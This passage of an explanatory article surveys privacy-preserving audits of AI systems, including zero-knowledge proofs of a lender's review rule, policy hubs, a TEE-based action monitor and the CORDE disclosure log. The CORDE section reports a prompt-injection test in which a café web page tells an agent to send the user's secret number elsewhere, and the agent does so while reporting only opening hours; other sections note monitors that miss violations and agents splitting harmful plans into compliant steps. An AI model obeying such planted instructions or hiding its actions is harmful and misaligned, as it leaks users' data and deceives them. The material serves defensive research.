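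Urania's guarantee, like Recorder's, doesn't automatically cover everything one person contributes. This hardly matters for Urania, because even someone with 25 conversations in the sample would have a combined ε of only 1.

Readers cannot verify these figures, however, because the study comes with no attestation that Urania ran with the stated settings. Google's servers also held the conversations in a form that its software could read. Cheu and colleagues hope to run this kind of clustering inside the Recorder system once it can use GPUs, which would let outsiders check the noise.

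## Checking actions against a policy while the inputs stay hidden

Recorder's noisy totals are useful for spotting trends, but the noise would hide a single violation, and an auditor often needs to know whether an organisation broke a rule even once. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the records, provided someone can write the rule precisely enough for a program to check it.

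Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the lender treats scores from 0.4 to 0.6 as borderline. Its policy requires a reviewer's signature on any refusal with a borderline score. An auditor wants to confirm that the lender followed this policy for a year, without reading any applicant's file.

### The rule as a predicate

A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of a given record. The lender's rule is:

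for every record: (refused and 0.4 ≤ score ≤ 0.6) → signed

The arrow means "only if", so every record must meet at least one of four conditions: the lender did not refuse the applicant, the score was below 0.4, the score was above 0.6, or a reviewer signed.

The lender commits to its records in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. It then proves that every record under that root satisfies the predicate.

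| Public | Hidden |
|---|---|
| The rule | Applicants' names and data |
| The root of the tree | Each score |
| The number of records | Each decision |
| The reviewers' public keys | The signatures, and which records needed one |

If there are 80,000 records, the auditor learns that number and that the rule held, but not how many applicants the lender refused.

The proof should check a digital signature against a reviewer's public key, because the lender could fill in a field reading "signed: yes" itself. The signature also has to cover the contents of the record, or the lender could copy it from one refusal to another.

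### Turning the rule into equations

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, shows how to compile a predicate into arithmetic that a proof system can handle. Each predicate becomes an expression that equals zero if the predicate is true and is positive if it is false:

- "a equals b" becomes (a − b)².
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two expressions.
- "A or B" becomes their product.
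- "For every record" becomes a sum over all records.
- A range check gives 0 if every value is in the allowed range, and 1 otherwise.

For the lender, let r be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, let v be 1 if the record has a valid signature and 0 otherwise, and let s be the score in thousandths. Equations alone can't express "below 0.4", so the lender adds a hidden number d to each record, and a range check requires d to be zero or more. Then s + d = 399 is possible only if s is 399 or less, and s − d = 601 only if s is 601 or more. Each record contributes

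r² × (v − 1)² × (s + d − 399)² × (s − d − 601)²

A refusal with a score of 0.710 and no signature passes because setting d to 109 makes the last factor zero. For an unsigned refusal at 0.520, no allowed value of d makes any factor zero. With d = 0, the product is 121² × 81², or about 96 million. A valid signature would make the second factor zero. No record can contribute a negative number, so one violation makes the total positive whatever the other records contain.

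The lender then uses a proof system such as Halo2 to show that it knows hidden values for which the total is zero.

The equations check both a claim and the evidence for it. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table lists powers of numbers and the steps that lead to them. A table containing only the correct entry 2² = 4 fails because it omits the step from 2¹. The lender's proof would also fail if a reviewer had carefully studied a borderline refusal but forgotten to sign it.

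Gabbay intends such proofs mainly for AI agents, which would supply one before acting. The agent's certificate would name the rule, the compiler version, the proposed action, the public data, and the key and settings for checking the proof. The receiving system would reject any action whose certificate failed. This would let the lender stop an unsigned borderline refusal before the letter went out, whereas a yearly proof would expose it only afterwards. Gabbay's paper is a short design without timings, and a practical version is still in progress.

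### What the proofs cost

Proving that a hidden number is within a limit takes little computation. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proves to another that a client's order is within a limit, without revealing the amount. For a 32-bit number, a 608-byte proof took 6.2 milliseconds to produce and 1.0 millisecond to check on a single ordinary cloud processor. At that speed, producing proofs of one comparison for each of the lender's 80,000 records would take about eight minutes. The full rule would take longer, because the proof must also check signatures and hide which of the four conditions each record meets.

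Proving that the approved model produced the scores takes more computation, but FlashProve does this even for language models, which are far larger than loan models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents ZKMLOps, a framework for running such audits, and applies it to credit scoring. In this example, a financial institution has to show an auditor that its approved model computed its risk scores from approved inputs. It commits to the compiled model and to a Merkle tree of the inputs, then gives the auditor both commitments, the proof and a key for checking it, while keeping the model's weights secret.

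The researchers measured small models on an Apple workstation, using two proof systems:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on income data (Halo2) | 110 | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33.2 KB |
| Logistic regression on income data (Groth16) | 110 | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 20.7 KB |
| Neural network on German credit data (Halo2) | 7,800 | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 20.8 KB |

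The credit network normally computes a score in 6.7 microseconds, so proving one takes about 110,000 times as long. But one workstation could prove 80,000 scores in about 16 hours, not counting the framework's overhead of roughly half a second per audit. A lender could easily do that once a year.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also report that image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters each took about 7.8 seconds, which they attribute to the software padding every calculation to the same size. But the largest model does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, and they ran each model only once. Someone should repeat the test before relying on the result for larger models.

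As with FlashProve, the proofs cover an integer version of the model. The rounding can change a result by up to 0.1%, enough to turn a score of 0.3998 into 0.4002, which would then need a signature. The lender and the auditor should therefore agree in advance that the rule applies to the integer score.

Full proofs take more computation than proving only a random sample of decisions, and far more than using a trusted execution environment. Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend them for on-demand audits, in which an auditor wants evidence about a particular decision that anyone can still check months later without trusting hardware. Full proofs also suit a rule that covers every refusal, since a random sample can easily miss a few violations.

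### Signed facts and a fixed program

An auditor can also check a rule with ordinary signatures. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions govern doctors and judges, which is to demand independent evidence when they act and leave their reasoning alone. In the proposed system, an AI agent can plan as it likes but cannot carry out high-risk actions itself. For the lender, it would work like this:

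1. The agent declares that it wants to refuse application 5,012. A program called the hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the facts it needs.
2. The agent collects those facts from independent sources. The scoring service signs the score, and a reviewer signs an approval. Each signature also covers the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an approval from another application.
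3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and makes sure that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed policy to the facts and blocks the refusal unless the policy permits it.
4. The hub adds the decision and its evidence to a tamper-evident log.

Salfeld-Nebgen gives the examples of prescribing a controlled drug and releasing new software. The software policy requires passing tests that cover at least 80% of the code, two approvals, no unresolved review comments and no serious security flaws. The policy is a few readable lines, so a lawyer could probably check it more easily than a set of polynomial equations.

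But the hub sees every score, and so does anyone who rechecks the evidence in the log. *Mandato* (2026) describes a similar system whose log can contain hash commitments in place of sensitive values, and a record of how the program evaluated each condition. Without seeing the scores, an auditor could check that nobody had altered such a log, but would have to trust the hub to have applied the policy correctly. Running the hub in a TEE would reduce the need for that trust.

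When a fact comes from a calculation, the agent in Salfeld-Nebgen's system can also submit a zero-knowledge proof or a trusted execution environment (TEE) attestation that approved code produced it.

### Why the reviewer has to sign

Suppose the policy only required that a qualified reviewer would agree with each borderline refusal. To check this, the auditor would have to show files to a reviewer, and those files would no longer be secret. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can provide a zero-knowledge proof for every computation that depends on outside answers, such as a person's judgement or a laboratory test.

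The argument uses an enormous table of random bits. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros and wants to keep the row's label secret. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by giving its row's label. A cheat could pick any row and send the same messages that an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. The verifier can expose the cheat only by looking up an entry in that row, which requires knowing its label. Any reliable check must therefore let the verifier learn the secret.

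If the outside source signs each answer, the verifier doesn't have to repeat the question, because the prover can show that it holds a valid signature on the hidden data. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation of this kind, given a standard assumption about hash functions. The lender can therefore prove in private that it followed its rule, because the rule requires a reviewer's signature and not just the reviewer's agreement. The reviewer still sees the files, and the auditor has to trust the reviewer to sign only honest judgements.

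### Proving how a model was trained

The auditor may also have questions about the lender's model. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, an earlier method for proving properties of training data and models. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves, one training step at a time, that training on the dataset produced those weights. An auditor can then ask any question that a program can answer from the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. The lender could use this to report approval rates for men and women in its training data.

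Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated the cost of several audits on rented cloud machines:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Whether a film recommender ranks an item unusually low, to within 5 percentage points | $0.42 |
| The same, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Whether 1,020 flower photographs resemble a copyright holder's work | $108 |
| How the film recommender would behave if trained on different inputs | $8,456 |

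The last audit costs so much because the developer has to prove the training twice. On three sets of images, the arithmetic needed for the proofs lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. But these models are tiny compared with modern language models, and proving the training on a single image took 47 seconds to five and a half minutes, depending on the precision.

ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture. It does not detect deliberately corrupted data or show that the data are genuine. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest combining it with proofs that the data came from a particular database and that the developer prepared them correctly.

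### Rules that no formula captures

The lender may also run a chat assistant whose policy forbids disclosing applicants' data unlawfully. Nobody can write "unlawfully" as a polynomial, but a language model can judge individual cases.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) tested this approach by running an AI agent inside a TEE, with a monitor that checks each action before the agent takes it. For exact rules, such as whether an action matched the agent's original plan, the monitor blocked every violation that passed through it and allowed every permitted action. For European and American privacy law, the monitor used a language model to judge each action. It blocked 81.8% to 100% of the violations and allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful disclosures, depending on which of three models served as the agent. The paper's summary that the monitor prevents any deviation is therefore accurate only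 for the exact rules.

Suppose the lender's assistant attempts 10,000 disclosures, 100 of them unlawful. With the agent for which it blocked 81.8% of unlawful disclosures, the judge allowed 92.5% of lawful ones. At those rates, it would block 82 unlawful disclosures and about 740 lawful ones, and let 18 unlawful ones through. An attestation that the judge had approved every completed disclosure would be true, even though 18 of those disclosures were unlawful.

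Duddu and colleagues answer that a verifier can identify the judge by its hash and test it on independent cases. They also suggest using several judges, or replacing the judge with formal checks where possible. Their proposal that regulators set a maximum share of blocked actions is weaker. In the lender's case, about nine in ten blocked disclosures would be lawful, so that share would mostly measure the judge's mistakes.

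OpenAI is trying something similar with business customers whose conversations it has promised not to keep. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The data stay on the customer's own systems, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* says the company will still keep images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review and reporting. Anthropic instead required business customers to accept 30 days of retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

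A narrow signal may be enough to trigger an alert, but it seldom shows what went wrong. Suppose an applicant tells the lender's assistant about an illness in a private session and later complains that the assistant passed the information on. The lender has to find out what happened, but the applicant doesn't want the lender's staff to read the session.

### Declaring a disclosure before making it

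Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, propose a rule they call "confine or declare". A user's data stay inside a TEE unless the system first declares them, meaning that it records the exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read. Their system, CORDE, works as follows:

1. The model and the agent's software run in one TEE, and the log runs in another. Before sending any data, the user's device checks the model's TEE by attestation and confirms which log it writes to. This stops the provider from keeping two logs.
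2. When the agent wants to send something out, such as a web search, the software submits a declaration and waits for the log to confirm that it has stored it.
3. The software then releases exactly the declared data to the declared recipient. Without a confirmation, it sends nothing.
4. The log numbers each user's declarations and signs the latest number on request. If the user receives declarations 1 to 6 and 8 when the latest number is 8, one is missing.

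The researchers tested the system on an invented leak. A user gave the agent a secret reference number, told it not to share the number, and then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an attacker's instruction to send the number to another address without telling the user. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the secret number.

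The researchers then wrote a complaint on the user's behalf, identifying the conversation but blanking out the number. A second agent, working inside the TEE, read the saved conversation and wrote a short report concluding that the instruction had come from the web page and that the first agent had acted without authority. The system showed the user this report, which did not contain the secret, before the provider received it. In the lender's case, the applicant would likewise see exactly what the lender's staff learned about the session.

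Declarations raised the average task time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, across 723 tasks that called simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. The outside servers received 13,402 requests, and every one matched a declaration. When the researchers made the log fail on purpose, the software sent nothing. The agent completed only 96 of the tasks, the same number as without declarations. A log running on three small machines could store about 880 declarations a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

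CORDE makes leaks visible but doesn't prevent them. In the café test, the attacker already had the number by the time the user could read the declaration. The second agent kept the number out of its report only because it followed its instructions; otherwise the provider would have seen it too. The stated reason for the leak, "execute the model-selected external tool", was not much help either, because it would fit almost any request.

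Shiina and colleagues leave prevention to other defences and assume that a provider will avoid misconduct that its users could discover. This is reasonable for a company that depends on its reputation, but only if somebody reads the log. The test tasks produced an average of 18.5 declarations each, so a person who ran ten a day would have about 185 to read. Software on the user's device could search them for known secrets, but it would miss disguised ones, for example if a provider declared encrypted text that only it could read. Shiina and colleagues expect providers not to try this because it would leave a suspicious record.

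### Wrong rules and false records

The lender could pass its audit without a reviewer looking at any files. If its model never gave a refused applicant a score between 0.4 and 0.6, the review rule would never apply and the proof would still succeed. An auditor who learns only the number of records and that the rule held can't distinguish this case from careful compliance. The lender could fix this by also proving how many borderline refusals there were, though this would reveal slightly more. The count still wouldn't show whether the reviewers had read the files.

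Gabbay accepts that no proof can show a rule is the right one, and leaves that judgement to governance and risk management. But a certificate identifies the exact rule, so experts can read it and object. Salfeld-Nebgen likewise guarantees only that the hub enforces the stated policy, and adds that an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the policy.

The lender could also falsify its records before committing to them. If it records a refusal as "withdrawn by applicant", r becomes 0 and the record passes. Gopalakrishna considers this a more serious limitation than the computing resources that proving requires, because a proof concerns the committed value, which may differ from the one in the official database. The proposed remedy is a TEE that reads the value from the source. Its attestation and the proof refer to each other, so nobody can replace just one. Gopalakrishna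 tested this only with a simulated attestation authority, and it would not help if the database were wrong.

Salfeld-Nebgen's hub has the same weakness, since it can confirm that a source signed a fact but not that the fact is true. Using several independent sources makes a false record harder to arrange. Expiry times limit the risk that a fact may change between the check and the action. In the lender's case, the rule could require a withdrawal signed by the applicant.

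The auditor can also compare the number of records with outside counts. If a credit bureau received 83,000 enquiries from the lender about new applicants but the lender committed to only 80,000 records, the auditor would have reason to ask about the other 3,000.

The lender could still use a different model for real applicants, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend also attesting the live service or keeping a hash chain of every answer it gives.

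### When the answers add up

Zero-knowledge proofs can still reveal a secret if an auditor asks for enough of them. Suppose the auditor could ask whether the score for application 5,012 was above 0.5, then whether it was above 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten answers would narrow the score to within a thousandth, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The lender's yearly proof carries little of this risk because it gives a single answer about all 80,000 records. The risk grows if the auditor can choose the records or change the rule.

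Gopalakrishna's system accepts only rules that a governance team has signed. This is meant to stop a compromised agent from registering a lax rule, but it also stops an agent from writing rules to probe the hidden inputs. Under ZkAudit, the developer can decline to answer an audit. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the extreme example of an audit that outputs the training data itself. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI's system limits what each review discloses but not what many reviews disclose together. CORDE doesn't limit the total either, though it lets the user see each disclosure.

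None of these systems has a privacy budget like Recorder's. Instead, the lender and the auditor can agree in advance on the rule, the set of records and the date, and the lender can log every proof it gives so that someone can later work out what the proofs reveal together.
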